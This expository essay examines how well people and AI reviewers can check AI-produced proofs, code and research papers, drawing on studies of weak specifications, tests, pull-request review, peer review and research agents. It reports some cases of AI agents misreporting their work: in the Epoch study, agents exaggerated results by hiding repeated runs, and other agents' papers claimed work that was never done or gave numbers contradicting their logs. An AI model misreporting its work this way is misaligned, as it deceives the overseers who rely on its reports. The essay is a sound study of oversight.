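Formal proofs can also apply to software. The programmer writes a specification of what the program must do, and a verifier checks a proof that the program meets it for every possible input. Ordinary tests check only the inputs they run.

The verifier cannot detect a specification that is too weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires the result to be at least 0. The verifier would accept a program that always returns 0, even for the list 5, 3, 7, where the correct answer is 7.

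Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, audited two systems in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. In the first, their reproduction of a published system, Claude wrote ten programs for each of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval, and the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of them. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs did not state what the result should be, so the verifier had confirmed properties such as that they would finish running, but not that they gave right answers. Another 3.4 percent stated something about the result without referring to a separate specification, and only 1.9 percent referred to one. On two harder sets of problems, that last figure was 2.7 and 2.3 percent.

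Of all the programs, 92.6 percent passed the basic HumanEval tests, so these figures don't mean that 98 percent were wrong. Vempaty and colleagues point out that a statement about the result can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification, and that the published system's example prompt didn't include one. They blame the practice of reporting the verifier's acceptance rate as if it measured correctness. The 94.7 percent is probably the most informative figure, because those programs had no proof about their results that anyone could rely on.

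The second system, their own, rejects any program whose proof doesn't refer to its specification. They tested it on two sets of Rust programming problems.

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest |
|---|---|---|
| Fully verified programs | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Verified programs that failed hidden tests | 124 (11.5%) | 229 (14.8%) |

Some of these failures may come from errors in the tests or in translating the programs to Rust, so the table doesn't show how many specifications were bad. The percentages also aren't the verifier's false-accept rate, which depends in part on how many wrong programs it rejected. A further check tested directly whether the specifications accepted right outputs and rejected wrong ones. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that were verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 had specifications that passed this and the related checks.

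The Riemann proof had an advantage over these programs because other people had written and vetted the statement to be proved in advance. In the second system, AI agents wrote both the specifications and the programs. An overseer can instead have someone else write the specification, but then that person has to work out what the program should do.

### What formalization leaves to people

The cost of checking formalized work has two parts:

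$$V = V_{\text{proof}} + V_{\text{statement}}$$

A computer does the first part, but people still have to do the second, which includes checking the definitions. That work doesn't grow with the length of the proof, so it was the same for Alpöge's 17 million lines as for Sernau's 76,000. This is why formalization works so well for famous conjectures, which are often short to state and very long to prove. For the classification of finite simple groups, the second part means reading thousands of lines. For a large program, the specification might be nearly as long as the program.

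Even a short specification can be hard to get right. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that deletes everything would satisfy it, because an empty list is in order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Programmers know about this error because they understand sorting well.

The Riemann proof shows that people can safely accept some work far beyond their own ability, including some of the most valued work there is. It doesn't refute the argument against cryptographic ladders, because V(d) was again within the overseer's budget. To formalize the earlier finding that a new training method makes language models more honest, someone would have to define honesty. They could define it as giving certain answers to a fixed list of questions, and a computer could then confirm that the model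 gives them. But a reviewer would still have to judge whether the questions measure honesty, which was already the laborious part of checking the finding.

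## Code review: tests that pass and changes that should not be merged

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments on whether AI reviewers notice bugs planted in short Python functions. One of the bugs was treating every year as 365 days long. If an insurer's program had this bug, a customer who paid 1,200 dollars for a year's cover and cancelled after 183 days of a leap year would get back 598.36 dollars. The refund should be 600 dollars, because half of the 366 days remain.

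A formal specification could rule this mistake out, but most software doesn't have one. Developers rely instead on automatic tests, review before merging and reports from users, and all three could miss the refund error. The tests compare the program's outputs with expected ones, so they pass if their examples all come from ordinary years. A reviewer who knows Python but not insurance has no reason to object to 365, and few customers will complain about 1.64 dollars.

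These checks also differ in the work and time they take. Somebody has to write the tests, but a computer can then rerun them after every change with almost no further effort. Code reading takes a skilled person's time for each change. Waiting for users to find mistakes takes no extra work, but it can take years, and the mistakes affect users in the meantime.

### Wrong programs that pass their tests

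Programming competitions make it possible to measure how many wrong programs a set of tests lets through. Their websites check any submitted program against thorough, usually secret tests and give a verdict. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used these verdicts to evaluate the tests in public problem collections, which developers use to train AI models. It reports that 60 percent of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a popular collection, are wrong.

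Some of these programs would give the right answer but take far too long. In one example, a program must add up the lengths of the paths from every node of a tree to its root. A simple program walks along each path separately. If the tree has 100,000 nodes and grew by attaching each new node to a random earlier one, an average path has about 11 edges, so the program does about a million additions. It does five billion if the same number of nodes form a single long chain. Random tests would almost never include a chain, so the slow program would pass.

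He and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe plausible wrong or slow programs for each problem and to write inputs that would make them fail. They took the expected outputs from human-written solutions that agreed with each other. This cost about 23 cents per problem. The table shows the percentage of programs accepted by their tests that were correct, and the same percentage for the tests in TACO, an older collection. GPT-4o and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote the programs being tested.

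| Tests and model | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO, small Qwen model | 96.4 | 76.0 | 53.8 | 17.8 |
| New tests, small Qwen model | 95.2 | 95.0 | 70.8 | 55.9 |
| TACO, GPT-4o | 99.8 | 97.0 | 90.9 | 63.3 |
| New tests, GPT-4o | 99.2 | 97.2 | 94.1 | 82.4 |

The model is right less often on harder problems, so the steep fall in the first row doesn't prove that TACO's tests get worse on them. If about one program in 40 were right, and the tests passed 90 percent of right programs and 10 percent of wrong ones, close to 18 percent of accepted programs would be right. But the difference between the first two rows must come from the tests, because the programs were the same. On the hardest problems, better tests tripled the share of accepted programs that were right.

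The false-accept rate also depends on what the experimenter counts as wrong. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that extra tests, made by altering existing inputs, cut the false-positive rate of its problem collection from 62 to 4 percent. That figure excludes correct programs that are too slow, which the paper acknowledges were still a significant problem. He and colleagues report that these slow programs make up 46 percent of the programs that pass the collection's tests.

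Weak tests matter more when developers train a model to pass them. A study by He and colleagues trained a small model on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with the study's own tests. With ten tries per problem, the first version solved 57 percent of 105 new problems and the second solved 65 percent. With a single try, they solved 37 and 39 percent, a gap too small to mean much on 105 problems.

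### What maintainers reject

In open-source software, a pull request is a proposed change to a shared program. The program's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version. They usually want more than working code, because they will have to maintain it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared tests with human review in a small study, *Research Update* (2025). Its researchers gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose code passed the human-written tests 38 percent of the time. They then read 15 of its submissions, four of which had passed every test, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. All four of those lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, and one did not implement the main function correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average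 to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original programmers took to do the tasks from scratch.

The researchers were not maintainers of these projects, and four passing submissions is a tiny sample. METR (2026) addressed both limitations by having four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each one. METR concludes that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed, even after adjusting for inconsistent reviewing.

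The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted would score 50 percent. After this adjustment, the models' scores from the maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the tests. Without it, the difference was 35 points.

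The maintainers rejected about 15 of 47 changes that their own projects had once accepted. Some of these rejections must reflect taste, or context that the reviewers no longer had. That makes a merge decision a poor substitute for a known answer, but it doesn't explain the whole gap between the AI models' test scores and the maintainers' decisions. When METR counted every change that the maintainers rated at least 80 percent of the way to being mergeable, about 85 percent of the human changes passed, but the AI models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

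The maintainers rejected changes for reasons including failure to fix the issue, broken code elsewhere, and poor style. Claude Opus 4 improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly by producing changes that passed the tests where the earlier model's would have failed, but the maintainers still rejected these changes for code quality alone. METR points out that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed.

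Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because their writers meant to check one particular solution, not every valid one. METR did a small check of this and found only one issue out of 27 for which maintainers would have accepted a change that the tests rejected.

Merging is weak evidence that anyone checked what a change was supposed to do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes by AI agents that were meant to make software faster. Of 30 merged changes, 18 met the study's standard for a real improvement, while 9 had no significant gain or slowed the program down. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code. Such tests may show that the change broke nothing, but they can't show that it made anything faster. A reviewer could easily identify them by running every new test on the old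 version.

Rejection is not a reliable sign of bad code either. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, cite a study in which only 35.7 percent of rejected changes by AI agents reflected a clear failure by the agent. Others duplicated existing work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on a manual inspection of 717 pull requests by agents, also concludes that merge and rejection outcomes alone cannot measure how well agents perform.

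### Reviewers looking for planted flaws

Researchers can plant a flaw in code and measure how often reviewers find it. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review a change with two vulnerabilities: an error message that revealed sensitive information and a weak cryptographic algorithm. Participants told to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect the vulnerabilities as those told only to review the code. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when it was tailored to the two flaws.

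*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) reports an earlier experiment in which reviewers were warned, after their first attempt, that the code contained a vulnerability. Many who had missed it then found it. So a reviewer can have the skill and time to find a flaw and still miss it because they are thinking about something else. This is a problem for overseers, because a warning about security helps only against security flaws, and an AI system may make mistakes of a kind that nobody thought to warn about.

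In 2024, OpenAI tried to help reviewers with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize code. The team, which included Leike, used his idea of damaging answers on purpose (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors were also supposed to make sure that an AI critic missed the bug at least once in three tries.

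Other contractors then reviewed the damaged code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the reviewers made fewer comments. Some reviewers also didn't know the software libraries the code used, and some of the bugs were hard to find.

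The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include both the planted bug and an imaginary one. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, but they still reported more false bugs than contractors working without it.

In another test, the critic examined ChatGPT answers that a person had rated flawless. Where it reported a problem, a second person who saw the criticism agreed 24 percent of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When people rerated flawless answers without any criticism, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6 percent of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24 percent covers only answers in which it reported a problem. A mistaken criticism would also have counted as a success if the second person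 believed it.

Planting the bugs was important for training as well as testing. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse, and McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because people disagreed more about which criticism was best when they had no known bug to look for. But they acknowledge that planted bugs are quite different from the mistakes models naturally make. Their collection of natural bugs was also limited, because it contained only bugs that a person had already caught. The code was also short, whereas a serious bug in a large program may involve many lines that each look fine.

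More recent results vary widely. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, AI reviewers caught from 0 to 100 percent of the planted bugs, depending on the model and on whether the code alone revealed the mistake. They could spot a flat tax rate where there should have been several brackets, because the arithmetic looked wrong. Other bugs broke conventions that the code did not mention. In one, the code treated an aircraft as due for maintenance only if it had reached its limits on both flying hours and flights, though either should have been enough. The percentages are rough because each experiment used only five functions, but a reviewer who doesn't know a rule plausibly can't notice that the code breaks it.

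*GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that GitHub's AI reviewer frequently missed serious vulnerabilities and commented mostly on minor matters such as style and spelling. In *CyberDual* (October 2026), the AI reviewers caught 85 to 91 percent of the vulnerabilities planted in real software. The two studies used different code, so comparing them doesn't measure progress exactly, but the best AI reviewers have clearly become much more useful.

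### Confirming a vulnerability and ruling one out

Better AI reviewers strengthen Paul Christiano's argument about software security. He agrees that it is extremely hard to tell whether a program is secure, because a defender has to search all of it for a flaw that an attacker could have hidden in one place. But he thinks a correctly identified vulnerability is usually quite easy to confirm, so AI critics could help people in the way Leike proposes.

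Christiano challenged sceptics to produce a program with a vulnerability that is really hard to confirm. One sceptic answered that people would mostly fail to recognize such an example even if they saw one, so the lack of known examples proves little. The sceptic suggested looking at contests for writing deliberately confusing C code. This reply is somewhat persuasive for flaws that someone can only argue for, but much less so for a vulnerability with a working attack, because anyone can run the attack on an isolated copy of the program and see whether it succeeds.

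Christiano's claim is about correct reports, and critics also make incorrect ones. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes how Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Only one survived the maintainers' review. The maintainers could tell the difference, which supports Christiano, but they had to investigate all five. Dismissing a false report can be harder than confirming a true one, since it means showing that a flaw isn't there. Maintainers could avoid much of this work by considering only reports that come with a working attack, but they would then ignore some real flaws.

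Fixing every flaw that a critic reports doesn't show that none remain, as sceptics object, but a good critic's silence is still evidence. Suppose one change in five has a serious flaw, and a critic catches 90 percent of flawed changes and raises no false alarms. If the critic reports nothing, the chance that a change is flawed falls from 20 percent to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 2.4\%$$

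Out of 1,000 changes, 200 would have a flaw and 20 of these would get through. Many companies would accept that for ordinary bugs, but it is less reassuring for vulnerabilities because an attacker may need only one. Running the same critic again might not help much, since it could miss the same 20. If developers trained the programming model to get its code past this critic, the critic's 90 percent detection rate would probably fall, for the reason Bowkis and colleagues give about human approval.

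John Wentworth's example is harder for Christiano. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he imagines outsourcing part of an app, receiving a big chunk of C code, and wanting to know whether it does what he wants and whether it has security holes. Formal verification could answer both questions in principle, but Wentworth thinks specifying what he wants would be at least as much work as writing the code. He also expects a security expert would distrust the verifier's assumptions. A critic that points out individual flaws would help him, but once it had no more flaws to report, he would still have to decide whether to use the code.

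Reviewers can send back code that they can't follow, but they can also feel sure about code and overlook a flaw. The experiments on planted vulnerabilities suggest that this is more common than one commenter expects, since many developers missed flaws that they could find once someone told them to look. The commenter's suggestion to design systems that tolerate some errors seems more promising. For example, Wentworth could run the contractor's code where it has no access to customers' data, so that a security hole would do less damage.

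Another commenter points out that checking code can be harder than writing it, because a programmer can stick to methods they understand, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever the author chose. This is an exception to Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation, and may become more common if AI systems write code in ways people wouldn't.

### More code than reviewers can read

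Reviewers also have much more code to read than they used to. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. At the same reading speed, a team that used to spend five hours a week reading code would need 40 hours to read eight times as much.

Many projects seem to have responded by reviewing less. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4 percent of pull requests by AI agents had no recorded human review. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that, among merged pull requests, the submitter did the merging for 77.5 percent of those by agents and 57.6 percent of those by humans. Some submitters surely read the code without leaving a record, but a check by whoever proposed the change isn't independent.

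AI assistance can add to reviewers' work. In a randomized trial at Meta in late 2024, described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), an AI system suggested code in response to reviewers' comments. Reviewers who could see the suggestions spent 5.5 percent longer on each change, because they felt responsible for checking the AI's code as well as the author's. The slowdown disappeared when Meta collapsed the suggestions for reviewers and showed them in full only to authors, partly because this left the first check of the AI's code to the authors.

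When reviewers read less, more of the checking falls to users. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 4,505 changes that AI agents had made to popular open-source projects, mostly in the first half of 2025. Within 30 days, 4.5 percent needed a further change that directly fixed a problem they had introduced. Among merges from the same period, the rate was 3.7 percent for agents and 2.3 percent for people. Within the same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). About half of the problems found within 30 days were found in the first week.

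These figures are low compared with METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed tests, but the two studies measure different things. Most of what maintainers dislike about a change, such as clumsy code or poor documentation, doesn't lead to an urgent fix. The 30-day figure also leaves out bugs that maintainers didn't know about by then, such as the refund error, which wouldn't show up until the next leap year, or a vulnerability that an attacker had found and kept secret.

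The team looked for signs, visible when a change was merged, that it would later need a fix. Overall, changes that needed a fix looked nearly identical to those that didn't. Within a project, though, a change with ten times as many commits (separately saved steps) as another had about six times the odds of needing a fix. A reviewer with limited time might start with the changes that have the most commits.

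### What a failing input can settle

A failing input is the closest thing in code review to the factors of a number, because anyone can easily check it by running the program and seeing the wrong result. The table shows how easily the answers to a reviewer's other questions can be checked.

| Claim about a change | Evidence that would settle it | Work for the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| It sometimes gives a wrong result | An input and the right result | One run |
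| An attacker can break in | A working attack | One run on an isolated copy |
| It makes the program faster | Timings before and after | A few runs, and judging whether the workload is realistic |
| It has no flaws | A proof that it meets a complete specification | Checking the specification, if there is one |
| It will be easy to maintain | Years of later changes | A judgment made in advance |
| It is what the customer wanted | The customer's experience | Asking, and perhaps waiting |

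Even the first row depends on agreement about the right result. If a program crashes, everyone will agree that something is wrong. But to judge whether a refund of $598.36 is correct, someone has to know that the policy counts the actual days of the year. Checking a failing input therefore takes more outside knowledge than checking a pair of factors, because the reader also needs to know what the program should have done.

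When people agree on the right result, they can also use a failing input to find the change that caused the problem. Wentworth describes a project in which 100 workers each build one part of a product. The product fails, and a worker can't tell even afterwards whether their own part was to blame. Programmers are often in a better position because they keep old versions of their code. If a fault appeared in the last 1,000 changes, they can run the input on the version halfway back, see which half contains the fault, and repeat with that half. About ten runs are enough to find the change.

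Nothing similar exists for design. A maintainer may believe that a change will make the program harder to extend, but no input will demonstrate it, and another maintainer may disagree. In METR's study, the maintainers did not consistently agree with their own projects' past decisions. An experimenter who wanted to plant a design flaw would first need people to agree that it was a flaw.

Planting an ordinary bug is much easier, and the experimenter can count how many reviewers miss it, but they usually don't know whether the rest of the code is free of bugs. They therefore have to check whether any other bug a reviewer reports is real, and they can't be sure that a reviewer who approves the version without the planted bug is right.

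## Scientific findings: what it takes to judge a paper

A code reviewer can at least run the changed program, but a referee for a journal or conference usually gets only the text of a paper. The referee can judge whether the method suits the question and whether the conclusion follows from the results, but mostly has to trust that the experiment produced those results.

Researchers have measured how well peer review works in several ways that are easy to confuse. They can test whether two groups of referees agree, whether a referee notices a known error, or whether a finding holds up when somebody repeats the study. Referees could agree perfectly and miss every error, and a paper with no errors can still reach a false conclusion.

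### Two committees reading the same papers

In 2014, the organizers of NeurIPS had two committees independently judge 166 submissions (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*).

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 22 |
| First committee rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74 percent. The first committee could have matched that rate by rejecting every paper unread, because the second committee rejected 123. The overlap among accepted papers is more informative. The committees accepted 44 and 43 papers, with 22 in common, while random picks would have had about 11 in common. The reviewing was clearly better than chance, but each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted.

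NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with similar results. Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 23.0 percent of papers, with an acceptance rate of 22.7 percent. Leike's figure of 77 percent agreement comes from this result, but rejecting every paper would have matched a committee's decisions 77.3 percent of the time.

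Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half of the variation in the 2014 reviewers' scores to subjective opinion. They also compared the scores with the papers' later citation counts, tracing 680 rejected papers to where they eventually appeared. Scores were positively correlated with citations among rejected papers but uncorrelated among accepted ones. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence, though, so they don't show whether a paper's findings are true.

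### Errors planted in manuscripts

Medical journals have tested their reviewers by sending them papers with deliberate errors. *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (Baxt et al., 1998) describes how the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent its reviewers a paper on a fictitious drug trial with ten major errors. Of the 203 who returned a review, 68 percent did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Reviewers who recommended rejection found 39 percent of the major errors, compared with 17 percent for those who recommended acceptance.

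In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) describe a larger study at the *BMJ*. They gave 607 reviewers a series of papers with nine major errors each. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors, or 29 percent. Some reviewers then received training, which made little difference.

Journals use several referees partly because one may catch what another misses. If each of three referees independently had a 29 percent chance of noticing any given error, all three would miss it 36 percent of the time. But some errors are much easier to notice than others. Suppose each referee has a 50 percent chance of noticing each error in the easier half and an 8 percent chance of noticing each error in the harder half. The average is still 29 percent, but all three referees would miss 45 percent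 of the errors, mostly the harder ones, because adding referees helps less with errors that are hard to notice.

Experts also struggle with tasks narrower than reviewing a whole paper. *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* describes a study in which PhD-level specialists checked individual claims from AI-generated research reports in their own fields. The researchers had mixed in claims whose answers they knew, and the specialists judged 60.8 percent of those correctly. Checking a single claim could require reading and comparing several long documents.

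### Repeating the study

Rerunning a study's code on the same data takes much less work than collecting new data, but it tests less. Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, checked 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. They could fully reproduce more than 85 percent of the results from the original materials. Yet about a quarter of the studies contained coding errors, which referees had evidently not caught. Such errors don't prevent reproduction, because a program with a mistake gives the same wrong number every time. When the team tried other reasonable ways of analyzing the data, about 30 percent of the results did not hold up.

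Projects that collect new data have found larger problems. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*, repeated 100 psychology studies. Statistically significant effects, which chance alone would rarely produce, appeared in 97 percent of the original studies but only 36 percent of the replications, and the effects in the replications were on average about half as large. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Replicability of the Social and Behavioural Sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers across many fields. About half of the papers replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

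All of these papers had passed peer review, yet a reader who took publication in a good psychology journal as proof that a finding would replicate would have been wrong more often than right. The replication failure rate isn't the referees' false-accept rate, because a replication can fail to detect a real effect and the failure rate doesn't count the false findings that referees rejected.

### An AI-written paper that passed review

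Peer review is nevertheless a common test for research by AI systems. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments on a computer and writes up the results. With the organizers' consent, the team submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One of the three manuscripts received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as planned.

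The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, so it would have accepted about two out of three typical papers. The team had also picked the most promising work by hand at each stage. It judged that none of its three papers was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32 percent. The experiment shows that an AI-written paper could get through a lenient review, but it gives little evidence about whether the paper's findings were right.

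Lu and colleagues also built an automated reviewer and compared its decisions with the conferences' own. The table shows its results on papers from 2025, after its training data ended, alongside those of human reviewers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers.

| | Human reviewers | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
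| Share of rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% |

The program matches human reviewers in the first row, but it would accept three times as large a share of the papers that a conference had rejected. If one in ten submissions deserved acceptance, about 24 percent of the papers that human reviewers accepted would deserve it, compared with about 15 percent of those that the program accepted. Here "deserve" only means that a conference committee had accepted the paper, so both columns measure agreement with other reviewers.

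### Grading by people who had worked on the same question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wanted a stricter test than blind review. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made them public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting changes in the character of the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. An AI agent received the central question of each paper, but not the paper, and had to write its own paper on that question. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing for a conference.

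The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with 3,000 dollars of credit for the model, additional credit for GPUs, and full access to the web. They had six days, including a 24-hour extension that the team granted because both agents had submitted drafts they rated as weak rejects. They handled all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of GPU experiments, and the only human help they got was with one bug in the software that ran them. The papers scored 2 (reject) and 1 (strong reject) out of 6.

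The second paper's main fault was concluding that no signal from the model's internal workings would help detect changed data. The agent had tried six statistics computed from those workings and found that none helped. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap". A reader can see this mistake in the text without rerunning anything. Other questions are harder for an outsider to judge, such as whether the five personality traits that the first agent studied were a sensible choice or just convenient.

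The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas early, after small tests that could not have shown much. The team found no sign that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments, which nobody could have established from the papers alone. The two agents had worked for about 290 hours in total, so the team spent about one hour reading for every three hours of agent time. That ratio is far higher than the one in eighty Leike estimated for conference papers, but the team was trying to explain the failures, and a yes-or-no verdict would have taken less time.

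The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished PDF. The reviewer did surprisingly well. It never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews included many of the human experts' criticisms, though mixed in with minor complaints. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues see this as a hint that AI systems may be better at judging research than at doing it. They also point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything, like the committee that rejects every paper unread, would have had the same record. Including some good papers in the test would fix this.

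There were only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the result probably doesn't depend on one model. The graders' expertise is the more basic limitation. They could judge the agents' work well because they had spent months on the same question, so they had already done most of the work of solving it before they began checking.

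### Checking papers against the files behind them

Scientists can make a paper easier to judge by deciding in advance what it must show. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions a successful one must meet. Nine AI agents then each wrote 15 papers. An AI judge compared every paper with the agent's code and logs.

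None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The most common reasons were claims about work the agent never did, mismatches between the paper and its code, and numbers that contradicted the logs. Six of the nine agents never passed the integrity check. The best, GPT-6 Astra, passed it on 11 of its 15 papers.

The agents took an average of 14.4 hours to produce each paper, and the judge took 28 minutes to evaluate it. The 28 minutes don't include the time scientists spent writing and correcting the conditions. As with a formal proof, people had already done the part that was hardest to automate. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so a paper could meet them all and still be wrong in a way the scientist had not thought to rule out.

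The verdicts also depend on the judge, GPT-6 Astra, the same model that wrote the papers with the best integrity results. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a model from a different company regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions. It passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had but ranked the companies' agents in the same order, so the comparison between the agents may be sound even though the pass rates are not.

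Alfaqeeh and colleagues then checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. They found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, a paper might give the accuracy of a new method as 91.3 percent when that figure came from a run of the old one. Searching the files for "91.3" would find it and wrongly confirm the claim. In their data, this kind of search accepted 87 to 95 percent of the misattributed numbers.

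Their own program also uses the words around each number to work out which run it should have come from. When it certified a number, people agreed in 78 of 85 cases. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims, and most of the rest were fine too. An AI model given the same evidence accepted more of the good numbers than the program did, but also about three times as many misattributed ones. All these checks need the agent's files, which readers of ordinary papers rarely have. And a number from the right run may still come from a badly designed experiment.

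### A score that could be inflated

Checking should be easier when research has a numerical goal. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a technique for training language models. Epoch measured how much the agents improved on a standard method and compared this with the improvement from SDPO, a technique that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time.

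Both models' write-ups implied success. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. After Epoch adjusted for the slowdown and excluded improvements that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15 percent.

Researchers caught the exaggeration only because they did not take the score at face value. Both agents had repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a useless method more likely to look good by chance. Suppose a method does nothing, and its score varies randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 runs will be about 1.9 points above the average, and someone who sees only that run will think the method works. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the extra runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out, but the transcripts showed that both models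 knew what they were doing. Researchers could also have exposed the trick by retraining each method with new random seeds, but that would have taken more GPU time.

A score also can't show whether an idea is new. GPT-6 Astra later got the best result by partly rebuilding SDPO, with no mention of where the method came from. Its training data probably included the SDPO paper. Only a reader who knew the earlier work could have recognized the method.

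Kirgis and colleagues had found the opposite tendency. Their agents started with attractive claims and gave them up when the evidence went against them. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models, but the results may also differ because Epoch's agents had a number to raise and Kirgis's did not.

### Cheaper error detection in economics

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) gives the best evidence that checking papers is getting cheaper. The two are economists at the University of Zurich whose project used AI to write 1,000 papers evaluating government policies, far more than they could afford to have people review. To find out whether AI could do the reviewing, they drew up a classification of research errors called CRED and measured the recall of different AI verifiers, which is the share of known errors each one found.

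The first reasoning models, about 18 months before the study, found around 30 percent of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 percent in papers with a single error. The lowest price for finding half of the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year. The *BMJ*'s reviewers found 29 percent of the major errors in the papers they reviewed. Those papers and errors were different, but typical human referees seem very unlikely to come close to 99 percent on this benchmark.

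A verifier that objected to every sentence would find every error, so recall has to be read alongside precision, the share of reported errors that are real. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert assess precision too, but for Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it. The 99 percent recall therefore comes from a different model than the precision results, and a newer model could have gained recall partly by raising more false alarms.

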